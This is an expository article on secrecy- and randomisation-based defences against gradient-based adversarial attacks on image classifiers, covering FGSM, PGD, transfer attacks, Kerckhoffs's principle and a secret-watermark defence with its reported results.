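# Defences that hide or randomise a neural network to stop gradient-based adversarial attacks

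## How gradient-based attacks work and what they need to know

Gradient-based adversarial attacks make a neural network err by changing its input very slightly. Even if a network labels photographs correctly nearly every time, a change too faint for a person to notice can turn its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". A small change chosen to make a model give a wrong answer is called an *adversarial perturbation*. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013. Most attacks since then have found perturbations in the same way, by computing the network's derivatives and using them to adjust the input so that the error increases.

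One defence is to keep the model's derivatives from the attacker. Defenders have tried mixing secret watermarks into inputs, planting traps in the model, transforming inputs under a secret key, transforming them at random, and keeping the weights private. These defences all rest on the argument that an attacker who lacks the exact model cannot compute a perturbation that works on it. But attacks differ a good deal in what information they require about the model, and some require surprisingly little.

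### A classifier and its gradient

An image is a list of pixel values $x$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a classifier first turns $x$ into one raw score per class. These scores are the *logits*, $Z(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1,

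$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}},$$

and the class with the largest number is the network's answer. All of this depends on the network's weights, written $\theta$.

A *loss* $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the network's answer is when the correct class is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log F(x)_y$. It is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

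Training differentiates the loss $L$ with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to reduce it. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the image $x$. The resulting gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which also makes training feasible, computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network.

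The attacker must also keep the change to the input within a *perturbation budget* $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed under a norm that must be specified. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and $L_0$ counts the changed pixels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in $L_\infty$, so every colour value may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

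### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack dates from 2014, when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Close to $x$ the loss is roughly linear, so a change $\delta$ raises it by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. An $L_\infty$ constraint limits the change to each pixel separately, so the loss rises most when every pixel moves by the full limit in the direction that raises it. The sign of each gradient entry gives that direction, so the attack doesn't need the entry's size.

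For a linear model the slope really is straight and the method is exact. Take a classifier with 784 pixels (a 28 by 28 image) and a single score, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where a positive score means the correct class and a negative score the wrong one. Every weight has size 0.05, some of them positive and some negative. The clean image scores +1, and the attacker may change each pixel by $\varepsilon = 0.1$. So the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel lowers the score by only $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. But there are 784 of them, all pushing the same way:

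$$0.1 \times 784 \times 0.05 = 3.92.$$

The score drops from +1 to −2.92. (This assumes that no pixel starts out so near black or white that it lacks room to move.)

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing to this classifier. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift in the score is zero and the typical one is $0.005 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$, so changing the answer by luck would take a shift about seven times the typical size. The attack therefore depends on the direction of the change, and to find it the attacker needs only the signs of the 784 weights, not their sizes, the constant $b$ or the score. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that, with $n$ inputs and an average weight size $m$, the score can move by $\varepsilon m n$, so the possible shift grows with the number of pixels while the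 change to each pixel stays the same.

They argued that deep networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen there, and the attack did work. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ pushed the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. (A quarter of the brightness range sounds like a lot, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people read the altered ones without trouble.)

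It is less clear whether linearity is the right explanation. These networks consist of many linear pieces joined at kinks, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that a clean image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, with more kinks along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Carlini and Wagner, however, had found that the target class's logit was close to linear along the straight line from clean image to perturbed image, with a correlation above 0.9. Both can be true, since the logit can rise steadily along a path that crosses many small kinks. The 784-pixel model is therefore a fair guide to why small changes add up, but a poor one to how far a single gradient, taken at one point, can be trusted in a deep network.

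### Many steps: projected gradient descent

If the slope changes along the way, the natural remedy is to take smaller steps and measure it again after each. Kurakin and colleagues had already done this when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the method, projected gradient descent (PGD), central to both attack and defence. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and then repeats

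$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the *projection*, which returns the image to the allowed budget. In the $L_\infty$ case projection is just clipping, as Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, spell out: any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit. A second clip keeps every pixel between black and white. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer puts that class in place of $y$ and steps downhill on the loss instead of up.

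For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8 on the change to each pixel, on the 0 to 255 scale. Seven steps of 2 total 14, so a pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit and stays there. On the 784-pixel classifier, every pixel does this because the gradient of a linear score never changes, so PGD with enough steps ends at the same score as FGSM, −2.92. On a deep network, the extra steps make the attack stronger. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, which they had trained to resist attack, classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

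The random start helps avoid a bad starting point, and an attacker can run PGD many times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The end points lay far apart, yet their losses were nearly equal, and no run found an exceptionally high one. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but their evidence came from networks whose gradients were informative. *Gradient masking* makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the perturbations that fool the network. Attackers have had to work around it by replacing the part of the defence that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA), or by averaging over many random draws (expectation over transformation, EOT).

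Unlike FGSM, PGD needs a new gradient from the model at every step, but both attacks use only the gradient's signs. PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, even after the model's prediction changes.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

Most earlier attacks looked for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, rather than fixing a budget and doing as much damage as possible within it. Bryniarski and colleagues explain that the field largely moved on because the set of images that the network gets wrong has a complicated shape, which is awkward to impose as a constraint, whereas a budget is a simple region that clipping can enforce. The older *minimal-perturbation attacks* are still widely used, though, and many defences owe their good results to being tested against them.

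DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that the label of } x + r \text{ differs from that of } x.$$

With two classes and a linear score, the smallest perturbation that moves $x$ to the boundary, where the score is zero, is $r = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$. For a real network, DeepFool treats the score as linear, takes this step, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. Because the steps tend to land on the boundary, the attack then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

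For the 784-pixel classifier, $\|w\|_2^2 = 784 \times 0.05^2 = 1.96$, so DeepFool brings the score to zero by moving each pixel by $0.05/1.96$, or about 0.026. The extra 2% takes the score to −0.02. DeepFool uses about a quarter of the budget, while PGD uses all of it and reaches −2.92. Both change the answer, but the difference between their scores becomes important when the model under attack differs slightly from the one the attacker used.

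With more than two classes, DeepFool has to find the nearest boundary. For each rival class, it takes the gap between that class's score and the current class's score, divides it by the length of the difference between their gradients, and steps towards the class with the smallest result. It therefore needs every class's score and gradient at each step, which means ten gradients for a ten-class network, where PGD needs one. It also needs the gradients' magnitudes, since a wrong magnitude gives a wrong distance. The search is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but it gets close. On two large ImageNet networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations more than ten times smaller than those FGSM needed to fool 90% of images.

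Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 2016, is slower and more exact. It picks a target class $t$ and, in its $L_2$ version, minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive while any other class's logit exceeds the target's, and it falls as the gap narrows. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ at which it still succeeds. A change of variables, $x + \delta = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh v + 1)$, keeps every pixel in range for any $v$. The attack takes a lot of computation. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of search over $c$ with 10,000 gradient steps in each, though most runs had nearly converged after the first 1,000.

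The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far past the boundary the attack goes. At $\kappa = 0$, the function $f$ stops decreasing once the target class's logit equals the highest of the others. At a larger $\kappa$, it keeps decreasing until the target's logit exceeds all the others by $\kappa$. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a widely used attack library, also describes an untargeted version, in which the logit of any wrong class must exceed that of the correct class by $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa = 0$ for their main attacks, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a slight further change may undo such a perturbation. Raising $\kappa$ makes the perturbation larger. In the 784-pixel example, if the score is the gap between the two logits, the attack ends at a score of $-\kappa$. It barely reaches the boundary with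 $\kappa = 0$, but with $\kappa = 2.92$ it changes every pixel by 0.1 and produces the same image as PGD.

Carlini and Wagner's attack needs the logits and their gradients thousands of times. The logits matter because of an earlier defence, defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image they tried.

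### What the attacker can see

Each attack so far assumes *white-box* access, meaning the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, weights and any processing of the input. A *black-box* attacker sees only the model's outputs for inputs they choose. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture and training data but not the weights, or the full published method but not a secret key.

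Defences that hide something try to turn a white-box attacker into a grey-box one. Li's dissertation *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2022) proposes secret watermarks as a defence, and uses the term *knowledge gap* for the resulting difference between what the defender and the attacker know. Li tested the defence against a "zero knowledge" attacker and a "partial knowledge" attacker, neither of which had the full model.

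But a grey-box attacker who can query the hidden model can still get gradients by training a *surrogate model* to stand in for it. Carlini and Wagner defended their white-box assumption as realistic for this reason. Attacking the surrogate works only if the perturbation *transfers*, meaning that it also fools a model other than the one it was computed on. Carlini and Wagner showed that perturbations with a high $\kappa$, computed on an ordinary network, also fooled the distilled one.

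Mądry and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses this way. Their CIFAR-10 network, which was trained to resist attack, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and seven-step PGD with full access reduced that to 50.0%. They then ran the same attack on a second network, with the same architecture and training but a different random initialisation, and passed the perturbed images to the first. Accuracy fell to 64.2%, so an attacker without the weights still caused about 60% of the drop that full access did. When the second network was instead trained only on clean images, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. A defender who tested only against that last surrogate would overestimate how well hiding the weights works, because most of the apparent protection comes from a badly chosen surrogate. The paper also reports that training a network to resist attack makes transfer harder.

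### Robust accuracy and the yardstick

*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack has to be stated because a weak one makes the model look more robust than it is. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method scored 51.31% under fifty steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. AutoAttack, now the usual standard, combines two self-tuning versions of PGD, a minimal-perturbation attack and a query attack, and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Its figure is still only an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed on more images.

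Adversarial training, the strongest widely tested defence, does not rely on secrecy. The defender attacks the network during training and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which amounts to solving $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014 and cut the error rate on FGSM-perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But training against a single-step attack can fail badly. In the 2025 comparison, a network trained with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 12/255$ had 80.23% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner attack, and most later work has done the same. The defender can publish the network's weights without lowering its robust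 accuracy, because the evaluation already assumed that the attacker had them.

The best CIFAR-10 robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published models, is 73.71% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. The model is a very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. The leaderboard's entry for the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. An undefended network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

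*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher figure, 75.28%, for MeanSparse, which it names as the most robust model, but that is the model's plain AutoAttack score. MeanSparse adds an extra operation to the Bartoldson network after training. When evaluators used BPDA to get usable gradients through that operation, the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. The paper's main finding is that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, by an average of 7.6 percentage points across the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models relative to comparable networks with ordinary training.

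## The argument from secrecy and its premises

Adversarial training gives robustness that survives publication of the weights, but it costs accuracy on clean images. A defence that hides something promises to avoid this cost. The network can stay an ordinary, accurate classifier, because the attacker supposedly lacks what they need to attack it. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

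1. An attack needs the gradient of the deployed model.
2. The defence prevents the attacker from obtaining or estimating that gradient.
3. A perturbation that the attacker computes on a stand-in model will not work on the deployed one.
4. So the attack fails.

Li, who proposed the secret-watermark defence, gives a full version of this argument. It starts from a formula for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's score by a given amount. Because the formula contains the gradient, Li concludes that a defender has to obscure the gradient. An attacker without the secret must train a surrogate model, whose gradient differs from the true one, and the watermarks are meant to widen that difference.

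The formula gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, but an attacker seldom needs one that small. On the 784-pixel classifier from the previous section, a change of about 0.026 per pixel is enough, and the budget allows 0.1. An attacker can therefore still succeed with large errors in the gradient.

An attack that succeeds without a gradient would refute the claim that attacks need one. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes a secret-key defence but also lists such an attack, the One Pixel attack, which uses an evolutionary search to find one or a few pixels to change.

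The claim that the attacker can't obtain or estimate the gradient fails if someone steals the weights or the key. It also fails if the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the score changes. Preventing estimation matters most because it is much harder than hiding the exact gradient.

How well perturbations transfer from a stand-in to the deployed model has to be tested empirically. The more they reduce the deployed model's accuracy, the weaker the premise that they don't transfer. For private weights, the transfer results of Mądry and colleagues are already evidence against that premise.

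Even if all three premises hold, it follows only that the attack fails. The perturbations still exist, and anyone who learns the secret can compute them.

### Five things that people call hiding

Defenders use words like "secret", "hidden" and "randomised" for quite different arrangements. These can differ in what the attacker lacks, how long the secret has to last, and what the defender can do after a leak.

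| Kind of hiding | What the attacker lacks | How long the secret must last | After a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret method | The design of the defence | As long as anyone uses the defence | The defender needs a new defence |
| Secret key | A small piece of information in a public method | As long as the key is in use | The defender draws a new key and often retrains the network |
| Fresh randomness | The random draw for the next prediction | One prediction | The next draw replaces it anyway |
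| Private weights | The trained parameters | As long as the model is in use | The defender retrains, but old perturbations may still work |
| Masked gradients | A usable gradient, though nothing is secret | Does not apply | There is nothing to replace |

Gradient masking differs from the other defences because the attacker may hold the entire model and still get derivatives that are zero or misleading. It obstructs only one attack technique, however. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that an attacker who knows about the masking can recover useful gradients by querying the model or choosing a different loss function.

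Many defences combine several of these. The watermark defence uses fixed secret keys and adds a little random noise to each input. Li describes this combination as randomisation, but only the noise changes. The same watermarks apply to every test image, so an attacker who probes the system repeatedly faces the same keys. Taran and colleagues prefer a keyed transformation that has no derivative, which adds masking to a secret key. When a mixed defence survives an attack, it can be hard to tell which component was responsible.

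### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Cryptographers have long accepted the principle, set out by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which proposes giving each copy of a network its own key, restates this as the requirement that messages stay safe even if the enemy captures the machine. A key is a better secret to rely on than a method because it is small and quick to change, while a method is handled by many people and slow to change.

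Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to neural networks. They accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace, meaning that the defender can efficiently generate a new secret after a leak, and non-extractable, meaning that someone who queries the system learns nothing about it. Fresh randomness qualifies, as long as the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. Their example of a bad secret is a single random vector that the defender adds to every output. An attacker who knows what the output should have been can recover the vector by subtracting that output from the one the system returned.

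A secret method does badly on this rule because replacing it means inventing another one. Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Li's "zero knowledge" attacker is of this kind, so the relevant tests are those against the "partial knowledge" attacker, who knows the watermarking method but not the keys. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven defences, asks defenders to grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. The defender can still keep the weights private, but replacing them requires training the model again.

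Secret keys look better, but their designers have to assume a lot. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) let the attacker have the weights and the algorithm, and keep only the key secret. They state that nobody can extract the key from the model or the training data, and that the key is "easy to replace", which is a stretch, since replacing it requires retraining the model. They also assume that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key. That is a strong assumption for a defence they suggest for self-driving cars, because anyone who buys a car can test it with their own images.

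Taran and colleagues are more open about the risks. They concede that an attacker who saw the transformed image before it reached the classifier could easily discover the key or train a differentiable replacement for the transformation. They therefore assume that the system runs on protected servers or chips, and want every device to have its own key.

A key can satisfy both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions and still fail to stop an attack. According to *Sitatapatra*, an opponent who can observe one protected system's inputs and outputs can use standard optimisation to find perturbations that fool it, without learning the key. The paper claims that these perturbations will not transfer to a system with a different key, so the defence stops an attacker from reusing one low-effort attack on every device. This protection is useful but much weaker than a cipher's, because a cipher is broken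 if someone can read encrypted messages without the key.

### Why the number of keys is the wrong measure

Following Kerckhoffs's principle, Li assumes the attacker knows both the watermarking algorithm and the database that the watermarks come from. The remaining protection is the size of the search, which Li puts at $k \times 256^{h \times w \times d}$, where $k$ is the number of watermarks, $h$ and $w$ are the image's height and width, $d$ is its number of colour channels, and each pixel value has 256 possibilities. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image, $256^{784}$ is about $10^{1888}$. Li concludes that finding adversarial perturbations by such a search is computationally infeasible.

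This count is far too high, even if we accept its method. The watermarks are photographs from ImageNet, which has about 14 million images, and the attacker in Li's worst case knows this. Counting the same way with Li's five watermarks gives $5 \times 14$ million, or 70 million, candidates. That is equivalent to a key of about 26 bits instead of more than 6,000, while modern ciphers use keys of at least 128 bits.

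But correcting the count would not help much, because a large key space only rules out trying every key. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has $26!$ keys, about $4 \times 10^{26}$, yet people solve such ciphers for fun by counting how often each letter occurs. Attacking a neural network is easier still, because the attacker needs only a gradient that correlates with the true one, rather than the key itself.

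The 784-pixel classifier shows how weak this correlation can be. Its clean score is +1, and a perturbation with every sign correct lowers the score by 3.92. Suppose the attacker has only a stand-in model, whose gradient signs agree with the real ones on a share $p$ of the pixels. Each pixel with the right sign lowers the score by 0.005, and each pixel with the wrong sign raises it by 0.005. The score therefore falls by

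$$0.005 \times 784 \times \big(p - (1-p)\big) = (2p-1) \times 3.92.$$

The label flips once the score falls by more than 1, which happens when $p$ exceeds about 62.8%. The attacker therefore needs to get only 493 of the 784 signs right. If 75% of the signs are right, the score falls from 1 to −0.96.

The chance of guessing 493 or more signs correctly at random is roughly one in four trillion. But a substitute model would be expected to do better than chance, because it learned the same task from similar images.

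The signs are also an example of a large search space that can be easy to search. There are $2^{784}$ possible sign patterns, about $10^{236}$, but each pixel contributes separately to the slope of the loss, so an attacker who can query the loss can flip one sign at a time and keep the flips that help. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, note that this takes one query more than the number of pixels, or 785 here.

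A similar rule holds for other models wherever the loss is close to linear. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived it for perturbations with a limit $\varepsilon$ on their $L_2$ length. A perturbation from a surrogate raises the target's loss $\ell$ by

$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. An attacker with the true gradient has $\cos\theta = 1$, so the cosine is the share of the full effect that survives the transfer. In the 784-pixel example, if the stand-in's weights also all have the same size, the cosine is exactly $2p-1$. The label flips when it passes 0.255, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. Li's premise that the surrogate's gradient differs from the real one is surely true. The defence needs much more than that,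 since here the two gradients would have to be nearly at right angles.

Attacks on real networks also tolerate errors of this kind. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) ran FGSM on an ImageNet classifier, keeping the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and choosing the rest by coin toss, so about 60% of the signs were correct. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a single step still made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, keeping the correct sign for the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradients. The misclassification rate was about 70% on all three.

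The 63% threshold should not be taken too literally, because it assumes that every pixel matters equally and that the gradient stays the same throughout the attack. In a real network, a surrogate could get most signs right and still miss the few that matter most. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) compared gradients for tens of pairs of surrogate and target models during a multi-step attack. The gradients were often poorly aligned and could drift further apart after some initial steps, making the surrogate's gradient a worse guide to the target's as the attack continued. This is the best case for the defender, so the transfer premise needs testing on each defence.

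But hiding the model affects only the angle. The formula also contains the length of the target's gradient, and Demontis and colleagues found that models with smaller input gradients were harder to attack. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports that, across several architectures and attack methods, perturbed images with larger gradients on the target model tended to transfer better.

If the defender halves every weight in the 784-pixel classifier and adjusts the constant to keep the clean score at +1, the largest possible drop is 1.96, and the attacker must get about 76% of the signs right. Halving the weights again reduces the largest drop to 0.98. Even an attacker who knows every weight then can't change the answer, so the defender has no reason to keep anything secret.

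### Randomised classifiers before 2014

The idea of protecting a classifier by hiding or randomising it predates work on adversarial perturbations in deep networks. It comes from spam filtering and network security, where attackers were already trying to evade classifiers. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed "information hiding" against attackers who probe a trained system, and adding some randomness to the placement of its decision boundary against attackers with a particular target. They called these proposals speculative.

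Barreno and colleagues also anticipated several later objections. Following standard security practice, they assumed that everyone knows the learning algorithm. They doubted that keeping the training set secret helps much, because an attacker usually knows something about the problem. If the system gives feedback such as "Request denied", an attacker can map what it accepts, and one who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes. Randomness makes the attacker work harder, but it also raises the system's ordinary error rate, and they left open how much randomness to use.

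Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008), in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, modelled the suggestion and tested it experimentally. They used SpamAssassin, a filter that adds up the scores of many separate rules, 619 in this case. They produced 100 sets of weights for the rules, and the filter used one of them. The simulated spammer knew all 100 sets and that each was equally likely. The spammer gained 5 points for getting a message past the filter and lost points in proportion to how much it lowered the message's scores.

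Without an attack, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. A spammer who knew which weights were in use raised this to 19.55%, and one who knew only the 100 possibilities raised it to 11.21%. Hiding the choice therefore prevented about 45% of the increase, although the filter still missed more than eleven times as much spam as it did without an attack. The secret was one choice out of 100, or less than 7 bits, which is further evidence that the number of keys is a poor guide to protection.

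Secrecy helped here because changing a message reduced the spammer's payoff. Biggio and colleagues give an example with two equally likely boundaries, in which getting past the filter earns the spammer 5. A change that gets past only the nearer boundary subtracts 3, and one that gets past both subtracts 6. A spammer who knows that the filter uses the nearer boundary makes the smaller change and gains 2 overall. A spammer who doesn't know expects to earn only 2.5 from the smaller change, which is less than the 3 it subtracts, and would lose 1 by making the larger change, so the best choice is to do nothing. An attacker who runs PGD on an image classifier faces no such trade-off, because changes within $\varepsilon$ carry no penalty. If a change that gets past both boundaries fits within that limit, the attacker uses it.

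## Secret watermarks mixed into the input

*Watermarking-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposes mixing secret images into every input that a network classifies. Li's dissertation, from a year later, tests how well perturbations from a surrogate model transfer to the defended network, using four attacks, five ways of embedding the images and two levels of attacker knowledge.

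### How a watermark gets into an image

Digital watermarking hides information in a picture, often so that an owner can later prove where the picture came from. The hidden information can be a string of bits or, as here, a second image. The changes to the picture are almost invisible, but *Fraternal Twins* (2017) explains that anyone with the original watermark can detect it by correlating it with the picture.

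The simplest watermarking methods alter pixels directly, for example by overwriting the last binary digit of each brightness value. Ordinary processing easily destroys these watermarks. Li therefore converts the image into frequencies and embeds the watermark there, an approach that *A Comprehensive Review on Digital Image Watermarking* (2022) describes as generally more robust.

One of Li's methods uses the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which rewrites an image of $M \times N$ pixels as a sum of waves:

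$$F(u,v) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{x=0}^{M-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} f(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i (ux/M + vy/N)}.$$

Here $f(x,y)$ is the brightness of one pixel, and $F(u,v)$ is a complex number that describes one wave. Its magnitude gives the wave's strength and its phase gives the position. Slow waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves the fine detail. To embed a watermark, the defender changes the magnitudes and phases and then transforms the result back into pixels.

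Another method uses the discrete wavelet transform (DWT), which splits an image into a smaller, coarse copy and three equally small images of the detail in different directions. With the simplest wavelet, each pixel of the coarse copy is the average of a 2 by 2 block of the original, up to a constant factor. Li embeds the watermark in the coarse copy. According to *An optimized digital watermarking algorithm in wavelet domain based on differential evolution*, a watermark there survives common processing because the coarse copy has most of the image's energy, while a watermark in the detail images is harder to see but easier to damage.

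A third method uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to factorise the image's pixel matrix into three matrices, then alters the largest coefficients. *Robustness and Imperceptibility Analysis of Hybrid Spatial-Frequency Domain Image Watermarking* (2025) notes that disturbing an image changes its singular values only slightly. Li's two remaining methods combine SVD with wavelets and other transforms.

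### Five keys, one network and a vote

The secret keys are five photographs that the defender picks at random from ImageNet, converts to greyscale and resizes to match the inputs. The defender splits the training images into five groups and embeds a different key in each group. The defender then adds a little Gaussian noise to each image, rescales the image, and trains a single network on all five groups.

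To classify a new image, the defender makes five copies, embeds a different key in each, adds noise and runs each copy through the network. A vote among the five answers decides the class. Li describes the method as needing little extra computation, although every prediction runs the network five times. On greyscale images, the watermarks barely reduce accuracy. Li reports averages of 99.30% on MNIST and 91.49% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, and says these match ordinary training.

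It is worth asking what a watermark actually hides. Li names the coefficients to change but gives no formula. In the simplest version, the defender adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the watermark's coefficients to the image's. The Fourier and wavelet transforms are both linear, so after transforming back the result is just $x + \alpha m$, where $m$ is the watermark image (or a blurred copy of it, if only the coarse wavelet part changes). The score of the 784-pixel classifier then becomes

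$$s(x + \alpha m) = w \cdot x + (b + \alpha\, w \cdot m).$$

The watermark changes only the constant. FGSM and PGD need only the signs of the weights, which stay the same, so keeping the watermark secret hides nothing the attacker needs on this classifier.

In a deep network, however, shifting the input can move it to another of the network's linear pieces, where the gradient differs, and training on watermarked images can produce different weights. Any protection has to come from these two effects. Their size has to be measured, and Li doesn't report how far the surrogate's gradients were from the defended network's.

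### Results against two kinds of attacker

Li tested an eight-layer convolutional network on 1,000 perturbed images. In both threat models, the attacker knows the architecture, the training images and the training settings. The "zero knowledge" attacker, T1, trains an ordinary surrogate. The "partial knowledge" attacker, T2, watermarks the training images with other ImageNet photographs in place of the keys and trains the surrogate on the result. The table gives the percentage accuracy on perturbed MNIST digits for three of the five methods.

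| Embedding | Attacker | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| DFT | T1 | 60.7 | 48.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| DFT | T2 | 62.7 | 44.2 | 90.1 | 84.6 |
| DWT | T1 | 58.9 | 28.5 | 95.6 | 93.3 |
| DWT | T2 | 51.9 | 29.5 | 91.7 | 80.9 |
| SVD | T1 | 56.6 | 13.7 | 94.7 | 82.2 |
| SVD | T2 | 42.7 | 13.3 | 94.6 | 86.8 |

The defence does very well against the two minimal-perturbation attacks, but so did simple resizing and JPEG compression in Li's comparison. PGD is far more damaging. It makes the network misclassify more than half the digits even with DFT, the best method, and about 86% with SVD.

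Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST followed a similar pattern but was lower. With DFT, accuracy under PGD was 40.6% against the T1 attacker and 39.3% against T2, while with DWT it was 14.4% and 12.8%. Under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, accuracy stayed above 70% with every method.

Knowing the embedding method helped the attacker less than one might expect. With DFT on MNIST, this knowledge lowered the network's accuracy under PGD by 4.1 percentage points but raised it under FGSM by 2.0. An accuracy near 60% measured on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the FGSM difference could easily be due to chance. An attacker who knows the method can still run the simpler attack that doesn't use it, so the lower accuracy in each pair is more relevant.

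The choice of watermarks seems to matter more. When Li took all the keys from a single ImageNet class, DFT accuracy under PGD ranged from 27.7% with vases to 44.7% with tobacco shops. This 17-point range is about four times the difference between T1 and T2, though Li concludes that the defence isn't strictly sensitive to the choice.

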